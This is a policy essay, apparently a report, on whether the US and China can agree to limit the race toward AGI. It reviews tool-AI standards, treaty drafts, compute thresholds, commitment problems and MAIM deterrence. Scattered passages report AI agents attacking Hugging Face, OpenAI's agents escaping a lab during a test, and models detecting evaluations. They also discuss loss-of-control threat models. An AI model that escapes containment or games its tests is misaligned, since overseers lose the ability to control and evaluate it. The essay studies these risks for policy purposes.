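### Tool AI under national standards

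Tegmark's alternative is to build only what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people currently want from AI, including new medicines, self-driving cars and personalised teaching.

Each country would set its own safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to show that their products meet them. AGI would fail, because nobody knows how to control it. Tegmark would apply the standards to development as well as sales, as governments do with research that could start a pandemic. Companies would have a strong reason to work out how to control AGI, because any that succeeded could sell it. National regulators would gradually harmonise their rules, partly to make exporting easier. The United States and China would together press other countries to adopt similar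 rules, so that developers couldn't move to a country with weak ones. Tegmark accepts that these rules might delay AGI by a couple of decades.

He wants the standards to be numerical. He says the accepted risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor is under 0.0001% a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a looser goal from the US regulator, under 0.01% a year for damage to the reactor core. No AI developer can give a comparable figure for loss of control. Developers' own leaders have offered estimates, such as Amodei's 10 to 25% for a catastrophe, but these are guesses, and a regulator applying such standards would immediately reject an application with a risk that high.

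The most unusual part of the plan is that it starts without a treaty. A commenter asked Tegmark whether he would support the entente if China clearly would not cooperate. He replied that the question rested on a mistake, because neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a domestic company to build something that would remove it from power, so each would ban uncontrollable AGI whatever the other did. He thought their leaders had not yet done so because a well-funded disinformation campaign had convinced them that companies would solve the control problem in time. A later paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

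Tegmark's plan seems to postpone the need for trust without removing it. A government convinced that AGI is uncontrollable can ban it at home without trusting anyone. But the ban doesn't protect it from an AGI that escapes in another country, so it still needs to know what its rivals are doing. Another commenter objected that leaders who are less convinced may accept some chance of losing control if the alternative is a rival taking over, and that they could enforce strict standards for consumer products while running a secret military project. In that case, each side would need either confidence that the other applied its rules to everyone, or a shared belief that AGI is very likely to be uncontrollable, which is the claim in dispute.

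The plan has a further problem if, after fifteen years, a company does work out how to control AGI. The race would then stop being suicidal, and whichever country had the method could use it to gain the kind of advantage that Amodei wants for democracies and fears for China. Tegmark hopes that by then both countries would be rich, at peace and used to working together. Even if they were, they would need an agreement about who may build AGI and how it may be used, and they would no longer have the fear of a suicide race as a reason to sign one.

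The line between tools and AGI is also hard to draw. Several commenters noted that Tegmark's definition of tool AI already includes control, so "build only tool AI" comes close to meaning "build AI safely". The definition is easy to apply to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because AlphaFold does one narrow thing, but it is much harder to apply to a general assistant. One commenter warned that a harmless superhuman assistant could be "one query away from outputting world-ending code", and Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants of that kind.

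That concession now means giving up more than it did in 2024. Companies sell general-purpose agents that write software and carry out long tasks unsupervised, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that at least some of the strongest would fail a serious test of control. A government that adopted Tegmark's rule today would probably have to restrict products that already earn a great deal of money, as well as a future system that nobody yet depends on.

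### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid Tegmark's most disputed premise by taking no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that if what supporters of a race already believe is true, racing is extremely dangerous.

The argument is that a race to superintelligence makes sense only on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a nuclear-armed state without suffering nuclear retaliation. This advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because with gradual progress other states could keep up or intervene in time. The second assumption is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Otherwise, China would have no reason to race, so there would be no race for the United States to win.

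Under those assumptions, a rival that sees the United States approaching superintelligence expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. It has reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before that happens, perhaps in a limited way with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Better security would give China more reason to attack, but if China can steal American research, the United States loses its lead.

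A country that avoids war still has to control the system. An AI that can defeat the armed forces of a great power can also defeat those of the country that built it, and the sudden leap in capability that would produce a decisive advantage would leave very little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so the race could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

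This argument is stronger than Tegmark's in one respect, since someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5% still has to answer the points about war and tyranny. It is also narrower, because it applies only if AI brings a sudden and decisive military advantage. A country might want a lead in AI for more modest reasons, such as better cyber defences or more influence over international rules. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that keeping a general technological advantage over China need not involve a race to superintelligence. Their argument applies to Amodei's 2024 proposal, with its "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991". It is weaker against Anthropic's 2026 paper on a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is closer to the more modest case for a lead.

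People who share this conclusion disagree about the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. So the danger may be low for most of the race and then rise sharply near the end, when there is least time to negotiate.

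Aschenbrenner claims that the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. They add that it requires a US government that treats alignment as an important goal, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance".

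### What an agreement would say

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same, but they don't draft an agreement. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, have drafted one of the strictest. Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper dated June 2, calls for arms control modeled on Cold War détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s.

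| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Ferguson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The US and China, then as many others as possible | Any states, but the US and China must join | The US and China, with a separate deal among companies |
| What it covers | Large training runs, large groups of chips and some research | Models above a computing threshold | Models about as capable as Claude Mythos |
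| Main rule | A ban on the largest training runs | Compulsory audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Stop such models from spreading |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Each state pauses its own developers | Not specified |

Both treaties measure training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

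Under the agreement, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. A council would govern the agreement, starting with only the United States and China because a smaller group can change the rules faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

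The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They include the restriction because more efficient methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could, after five years, match a model that takes about 240 times as many operations to train today. Without limits on research, the ban would slowly stop working, and governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* made the same objection to Tegmark's plan, predicting that within ten years governments would need to confiscate powerful personal computers. Rendall and colleagues concede that better algorithms are likely to defeat a moratorium in the long run.

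Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. Countries that break the rules or refuse to join would first face diplomacy and sanctions, and then efforts to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work. Katzke and Futerman doubt such threats would be necessary, because a state that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. That seems optimistic, since it assumes every government assesses the danger the same way.

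The draft, now a year old, controls the training of new models but mostly does not restrict the use of existing ones. Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that this would not be enough once AI could do a large share of AI research, because governments would then also have to control how people use existing models. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so an agreement would probably need to be more intrusive than their draft to have the same effect today.

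The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less. National AI safety institutes would choose a computing threshold, and developers above it would have to submit to audits during training. If the institutes thought that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals put their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They also reject the idea, popular in other drafts, of letting an international laboratory build models that nobody else may build.

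This treaty suits someone who thinks Tegmark's first premise might be true but wants evidence before stopping. Its weakness is that the evidence has to come from tests. The UK's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe, and models that can detect tests make the problem worse. The institutes also need the staff and authority to overrule some of the world's richest companies. The American one, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a top lab pays one senior researcher.

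Ferguson, a historian, is more worried about war than about the details of alignment. He compares 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China's leaders can see that American companies have models that can break into most computer systems, and that the US government says it wants dominance. They might therefore act before the gap grows, perhaps by asserting control over trade with Taiwan, which would give them control over its chips. Ferguson thinks such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume.

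His main claim about negotiation is that China should want a deal now because it is behind. The Soviet Union put off serious arms control until it had roughly caught up, but he thinks China can't safely wait, because it is vulnerable to an American first move. The United States also has reasons for restraint. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and its war with Iran has used up weapons that will take many months to replace.

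The history he relies on gives some reason for doubt. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Soviet Union was far behind and had good reason to fear American power. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. A government that is behind may see an arms control offer as an attempt to keep it behind, especially if the leading country continues to restrict its access to chips.

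Ferguson's deal would also leave much of Tegmark's problem unsolved. He wants Washington and Beijing to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to keep powerful models away from everyone else, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. That would help against terrorists and criminals. But the nuclear powers kept their own weapons and built more, and two countries that did the same with AI could still race each other to superintelligence. Ferguson does want the companies to agree not to release ever more advanced models to the public. This would limit misuse, but a model can escape from a laboratory before its release, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. Time is also short. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and by December 2026 eight months had passed since it announced the model.

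### Weighing loss of control against permanent autocracy

Many of Tegmark's critics accept that AGI might escape control but think a permanent dictatorship is more likely, or nearly as bad. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent autocracy at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it, several times his estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI. Tegmark replied that even someone with those beliefs would be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He said the United States and China could keep improving their controllable tools and deter each other, much as they do now. His reply is persuasive if China would also stop at tools, but much less so otherwise.

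Katzke and Futerman give an example of this choice. Suppose American leaders think that a superintelligence they build has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if they don't. If they regard a Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as human extinction, they will build theirs, even though they know it might kill everyone.

Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If the leaders expect China to keep control of its system, and think extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese domination, they should hold back. They should also hold back if an agreement would reduce the 20% to less than 10%. Even an imperfect agreement could therefore justify holding back, which is an important reason to seek one.

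The chance that China would go ahead alone is therefore one of the most important numbers in the dispute, but there is little evidence about it. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. They fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one. The warning is fair, but a government can hide its plans, and a country short of chips might behave in much the same way whether or not it wanted superintelligence.

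Both camps also tend to compare the total size of the two risks, but the choice depends on how much a race would change each of them. A 60% chance of permanent autocracy is not a strong reason to race if racing would only reduce it to 55%. Likewise, a 20% chance of losing control is a weaker reason for America to stop if most of that risk would remain afterward.

Racing might even make autocracy more likely. Scher and colleagues point out that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They admit that their proposed treaty carries a similar but smaller danger, because a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight to limit that danger.

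People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about which outcome is worse. During the Second World War, when scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Some Americans in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". Someone who agrees with Compton should reject the entente even if the chance of losing control is small, while someone who agrees with the slogan could support it even if that chance is quite high.

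## The argument that any agreement would break down

Even an imperfect agreement could justify holding back if it made a rival unlikely enough to attempt superintelligence alone. Sceptics reply that no agreement would achieve even this, because the rivalry that makes a deal desirable would also cause it to break down.

### Who thinks so, and what they mean

People who disagree about whether to slow AI development share this view. The US Treasury Secretary, who wants America to press ahead, says it can't pause because China won't. Amodei wants everyone to slow down, yet in November 2026 he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Chinese commentators have a different reason for doubt. In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Global Times, a newspaper the Chinese Communist Party controls, the technology analyst Zhang Xiaorong calls the American slowdown proposals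 "a sophisticated move by the front-runners" to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liang Huaixin, a researcher at a Beijing university, says the real aim is to preserve American dominance.

These people are not all predicting the same thing. Their arguments run together three separate claims:

- Rivals will not **sign** an agreement.
- They might sign one but would not **keep** it.
- **Trying** for one does harm, whether or not it succeeds.

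The Treasury Secretary's remark supports only the first claim, as does most of what the Chinese commentators say, at least about a deal on the terms now on offer. When Amodei calls a halt "infeasible", he is also talking about what others would accept. He makes a different objection when he calls it "undesirable", one that would apply even if everyone kept to the halt, because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

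Failed talks may do little harm if nobody signs, but if one side keeps a deal that the other secretly breaks, the honest side could lose its lead.

### The prize for cheating

Most treaties can survive some cheating because the victim can retaliate later. A country that breaks a trade deal this year may face tariffs next year. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described a situation where the threat of retaliation doesn't work. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. Repeated meetings don't help, because whoever is betrayed first dies and can't retaliate.

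*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to superintelligence, puts the chance above 50% that a country with sole possession of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then no longer make that country keep its agreements. The estimate is a guess, but a government could be tempted by such an advantage without being sure of gaining it. This mainly supports the claim that rivals would not keep an agreement, though governments that foresee the temptation may also refuse to sign one.

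Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon argued in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that the advantage from winning the race to AGI is smaller than people think. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. Fearon doubts that AGI would change this. A disarming attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. A country worried about missile defences could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities.

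Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, and it also weakens the case for the entente, since the side in the lead would gain less. But it doesn't cover loss of control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. It also helps an agreement hold only if governments believe it. A government that expects AI to defeat nuclear deterrence may cheat to get that AI first, even if the expectation is wrong.

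Quick detection can also make cheating less attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if each side can see the other break the deal, it can immediately resume its own work, so the first to defect gains little. A state might still defect if it thought one desperate sprint might win everything. That temptation would grow as the parties got closer to superintelligence, so an agreement could fail even after working well for years.

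### Why a promise today may not bind tomorrow

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer today fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. Fearon used this idea to explain how two rational governments could fight a war that neither wanted.

Suppose Northland and Southland share $100 billion of oil revenue each year for two years. Southland is stronger now and would have a 70% chance of winning a war. Northland is rearming, so by next year Southland's chance will be 20%. A war would cost each side $10 billion, and the winner would take all the remaining revenue.

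- **If Southland fights now**, it can expect 70% of $200 billion, minus the cost of the war, or $130 billion.
- **If it waits**, Northland can offer it at most the whole $100 billion this year. Next year a war would be worth only $10 billion to Southland, so Northland will offer it about that much and keep the rest. Southland gets $110 billion in total.

So Southland fights, even though both countries would prefer a deal that gave Southland $70 billion a year. Over two years, Southland would get $140 billion and Northland would get $60 billion, compared with the $50 billion Northland could expect from a war now. The deal fails because Northland will be able to take $90 billion next year, and nothing will stop it from doing so.

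Nobody in this example lies or misjudges the other side. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is Russia before 1914, which might have promised Austria that it would leave the Balkans alone but would have had good reason to push harder once its army had grown. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism explains surprise attacks like the gunslingers'.

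In the entente strategy, America promises to share AI's benefits once it has an overwhelming lead, and China has to decide now whether to believe it. If China doubts the promise, it has a reason not to sign an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two reasons for doubt. First, penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, governments change, and a leader with overwhelming power may want things that today's leader doesn't.

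But the commitment problem is a better objection to the entente than to a halt. The trouble in the example comes from Northland's growing strength. A promise about how to use superintelligence depends on the goodwill of whoever builds it, but under an agreement that nobody will build it, neither side gains that kind of power.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) shows why a halt doesn't completely remove the difficulty. In its economic model, two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The trailing country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it resumed after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasted, the less time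 the leader would have to notice and respond, even though neither country's AI had changed.

In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the deal after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal could last about 32 months. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they aren't forecasts. The pattern is more believable than the exact durations, and it suggests that a long pause would also need to limit the growth of data centres.

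A stronger state can also reassure a weaker one by giving up some of its strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals gain territory when they gained some themselves. *IAEA Solution* (2022) similarly finds, in a model of technology races, that leaders can sometimes persuade others not to compete by sharing discoveries, even if nobody can verify compliance. For AI, this would mean giving China valuable technology now, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan to keep advanced chips from the country.

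Patell and Guest reply more modestly that China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is close to one, or that it would last. Each doubt reduces how much reassurance China needs. It has to trust America only enough to think that a deal is safer than a race or a war.

### The same systems serve civilians and soldiers

An AI system that plans deliveries for a supermarket could help an army plan its supply lines. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector who checks what an AI model can do may learn about algorithms, training data and military plans, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Strict inspections therefore give governments a reason not to sign an agreement, while loose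 ones let them hide military work inside a civilian company.

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" with common standards that would make military systems recognisable, perhaps by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols for them. This could help governments negotiate limits on AI weapons. It would do much less about loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not military systems.

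With a limit on the size of training runs, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model was civilian, but they would still have to find the chips. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But a government might refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres even if it had nothing to hide.

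### More countries, and too little time

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could also fail if other countries catch up. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year, but Barnett collects estimates as high as 60-fold. If training costs fall at the same rate, a model as capable as one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years at the slower rate, which many companies and governments could afford. At the faster rate it would cost less than $5,000, and no treaty between a few governments could control it.

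Copying a model is easier than training one. A model that needed thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and its files would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Developers also give models away, and Chinese models make up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to the platform's data cited by the Global Times. These facts mostly support the claim that an agreement would stop working, because its members can't hold outsiders to it.

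The best reply is that relatively few parties matter for now. Chip production is still concentrated, and new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The United States and China lead in AI, and each could bring its allies into an agreement. Few researchers can advance the most capable AI systems, so others might notice if a government hired them for a secret project. This last safeguard will weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need to hire fewer scientists.

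Governments also negotiate slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks on nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed a treaty in 1991. If talks on AI began today and took as long, they would end in 2035, which may be long after the danger arrived. This supports the claim that rivals won't sign in time, and a treaty they did sign could soon be out of date.

Many treaties require members to give notice before leaving, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives an example of how the usual notice periods could be too long. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips to match its members and started building a data centre, members would need to be able to leave before the data centre was finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. About seven in ten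 of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

Negotiators could begin with something simpler than a complete treaty. Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would decide when it was safe to relax the rules. Amodei's smaller steps would also be easier to agree on. According to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*, he ranks a full pause as the hardest option, harder than a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A modest limit requires each side to give up less, so each has less to gain by breaking it, but cheating may be harder to detect. Inspectors can treat any large training run as a violation during a halt, whereas under a speed limit they have to work out whether a permitted run is making progress too quickly.

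### Nobody can punish a great power

Finke assumes that signatories can't switch off each other's AI infrastructure, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Other governments could impose sanctions on a country that cheated, but America and China are much harder to isolate than a small country. Reputation also matters most to a country that expects to need others, and a country that thought it was about to gain overwhelming power might not expect to need them. This obstacle is almost entirely about whether rivals would keep an agreement.

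One reply is that countries can enforce the agreement themselves. A country that discovers cheating can restart its own programme, and this threat is credible as long as racing is better for it than letting the cheater win unopposed. Gan's model relies on this threat. This kind of enforcement does not require a world police force, but the country has to discover the cheating in time, and its response restarts the race the agreement was supposed to prevent.

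Shared fear could make punishment less necessary. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that America and China have a common interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. Governments accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections during the Cold War because they thought nuclear war was intolerable, and Barnett expects leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI programmes to be frightened enough to enforce a ban. This seems right, but neither government appears that frightened at present. The fear also has to be mutual. If one government believes superintelligence would kill everyone and the other thinks it would merely be dangerous, the second may still think it is worth cheating to build it.

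### Whether trying does harm

The claim that even attempting an agreement is harmful needs its own evidence, because an agreement could fail without leaving anyone worse off. One danger is that only one side holds back. In Gan's model, some domestic safety rules make the leading country's AI safer but raise the risk to the world. They slow the leader just before the most capable systems arrive, so a less careful follower can catch up at that point.

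Other kinds of one-sided restraint also help in the same model. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, assuming the danger ends once the first country completes the transition. The 80% figure comes from a deliberately alarming scenario, so the comparison matters more than either number. The comparison suggests that the harm depends on when a country slows down and for how long.

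Governments could also respond to talks by preparing for them to fail. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some AI outside the monitoring system. Negotiators could reduce this problem by tracking chips before they announce stricter limits.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments don't know how close their rivals are. A faster and more open race would shorten that period, so if she is right, a slowdown might prolong the danger. Miles Brundage replies in the next chapter that speed is dangerous too, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on uncertainty about rivals, which an agreement with good inspections would reduce.

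Chinese critics expect the terms of the American proposals to do harm. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the Global Times that tests and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them. David Sacks, who wants America to win the race, makes a similar complaint when he calls the proposals "a regulatory capture". These complaints are a reason to avoid rules that protect the leading companies, but not to avoid agreements in general. A deal that left chip controls out of the safety rules might arouse less suspicion.

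### Predictions that help make themselves true

If Washington thinks Beijing will never agree, it has little reason to make a serious offer. Beijing then sees more chip controls and no offer, and concludes that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Each government thus helps produce the behaviour it predicted. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues similarly that the aggressive American approach to China is upending progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

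Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, says that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI as well as what it can do. He advises a country in the lead not to oversell how much AGI could change the military balance. Supporters of the entente oversell this when they talk about an "eternal 1991".

In Gan's model, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable if monitoring is quick and cheap enough. Each country holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race. Without monitoring, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so optimism alone would not prevent a race. The self-fulfilling-prophecy objection is therefore strong against the claim that rivals won't sign a deal, but unless they can catch cheating, it doesn't answer the claim that they would break one.

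Governments can also make the prediction true by waiting. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He rates a refusal to accept inspections and an unwillingness to enforce a ban as reversible, but better training methods and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. So a frightening accident might quickly weaken the political objections that sceptics raise most often, but by then the technical problems might be much worse. Barnett recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, which would be useful even to a government that hasn't decided whether it wants a treaty.

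### How much of this applies to companies

Unlike states, or Fearon's gunslingers, who had no sheriff, American companies are subject to a government. If Congress set limits on AI development, regulators and courts could enforce them, and each company could accept the limits knowing that its American rivals had to follow them too.

No one enforces a voluntary pledge, and companies have a lot to gain by breaking one. Anthropic, for example, is preparing to raise about $100 billion by selling shares, according to a Reuters report cited by the Global Times. Competition law can also restrict agreements between rivals, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times, but a company can improve its own safety without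 agreeing on a pace with its rivals.

| Reply to the sceptics | Between governments | Between American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties matter | Two main powers, for now | About five main developers, all under one government |
| The chip supply is concentrated | Governments can track new chips | A regulator can use this, but rivals can't easily inspect each other |
| Shared fear aligns interests | Only weakly so far | More strongly, since several chief executives say they want to slow down |
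| Modest limits give up little | True if the lead is much longer than the delay | Less true, because leads are often only a few months |
| The victim of cheating can restart | Yes, if it finds out in time | Yes, and it could also rely on the courts if the limits were law |
| Predicting failure helps cause it | Yes | Yes, since each company watches whether the others slow down |

Vaynman and Volpe add that companies sometimes join restrictive groups for profit, because membership can bring government contracts or protect their access to a valuable market. A government could therefore reward careful developers as well as punish careless ones. But American law can't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot in China. Unless Beijing set similar limits, a deal among American companies could slow them only as long as Washington was willing to let Chinese companies catch up.

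## Deterrence and resilience as substitutes for agreement

Some strategists accept that rivals may not keep promises about AI, and look for ways to avoid disaster that rely on them as little as possible. One approach is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to gain an overwhelming lead. Another is resilience, in which a state makes itself hard to cripple, so that it has less to fear from a rival's progress. The two approaches conflict because the threat of sabotage works only while AI projects remain vulnerable.

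### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, states respond to a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" by sabotaging its AI projects before they succeed. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

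Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. China has a reason to intervene whether or not it expects the United States to keep control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, including China, while keeping it would leave China facing an enemy whose weapons it may be unable to match. The dispute between Tegmark and Amodei over the odds of keeping control therefore matters much less to this argument than to the entente.

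The clearest example of a bid for dominance is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define this as fully autonomous AI research and development, which excludes scientists using AI as an assistant. Such recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise argues that the gap in capabilities is what matters, since America would not automatically become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

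States would respond in steps, each more serious than the last:

1. **Espionage**, to find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. **Physical attacks** on the same sites, for example with conventional missiles.
5. **Wider hostilities**, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

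Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry out these threats. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all this would fall behind its competitors. Each government would therefore expect a rival to sabotage any attempt at a recursion, and would have less reason to try. This partly avoids the commitment problem, because a state that can stop a rival doesn't have to trust it.

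Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger it. They also reject an American monopoly because rivals would try to stop the United States from building one. They deny calling for attacks. In their view, states will threaten sabotage anyway, and governments should make those threats less likely to end in war.

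To that end, they want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how. Developers would build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Governments would avoid hardening these data centres against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Later steps could include inspections and off-switches that several states control jointly.

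### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM tries to stop a project before its owner can use it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, helps to show why this matters. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

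where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $100 billion and has a 20% chance of success, and retaliation would do $10 trillion of damage. Victory would have to be worth more than $40.5 trillion.

The same formula applies to a state that starts a recursion under MAIM. If rivals sabotage the project, the state loses the $100 billion but may suffer no further damage. With D at zero, the project is worth attempting if success is worth more than $500 billion, and a government could easily value world dominance at more than that. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much weaker a threat becomes when a state that fails loses only its investment.

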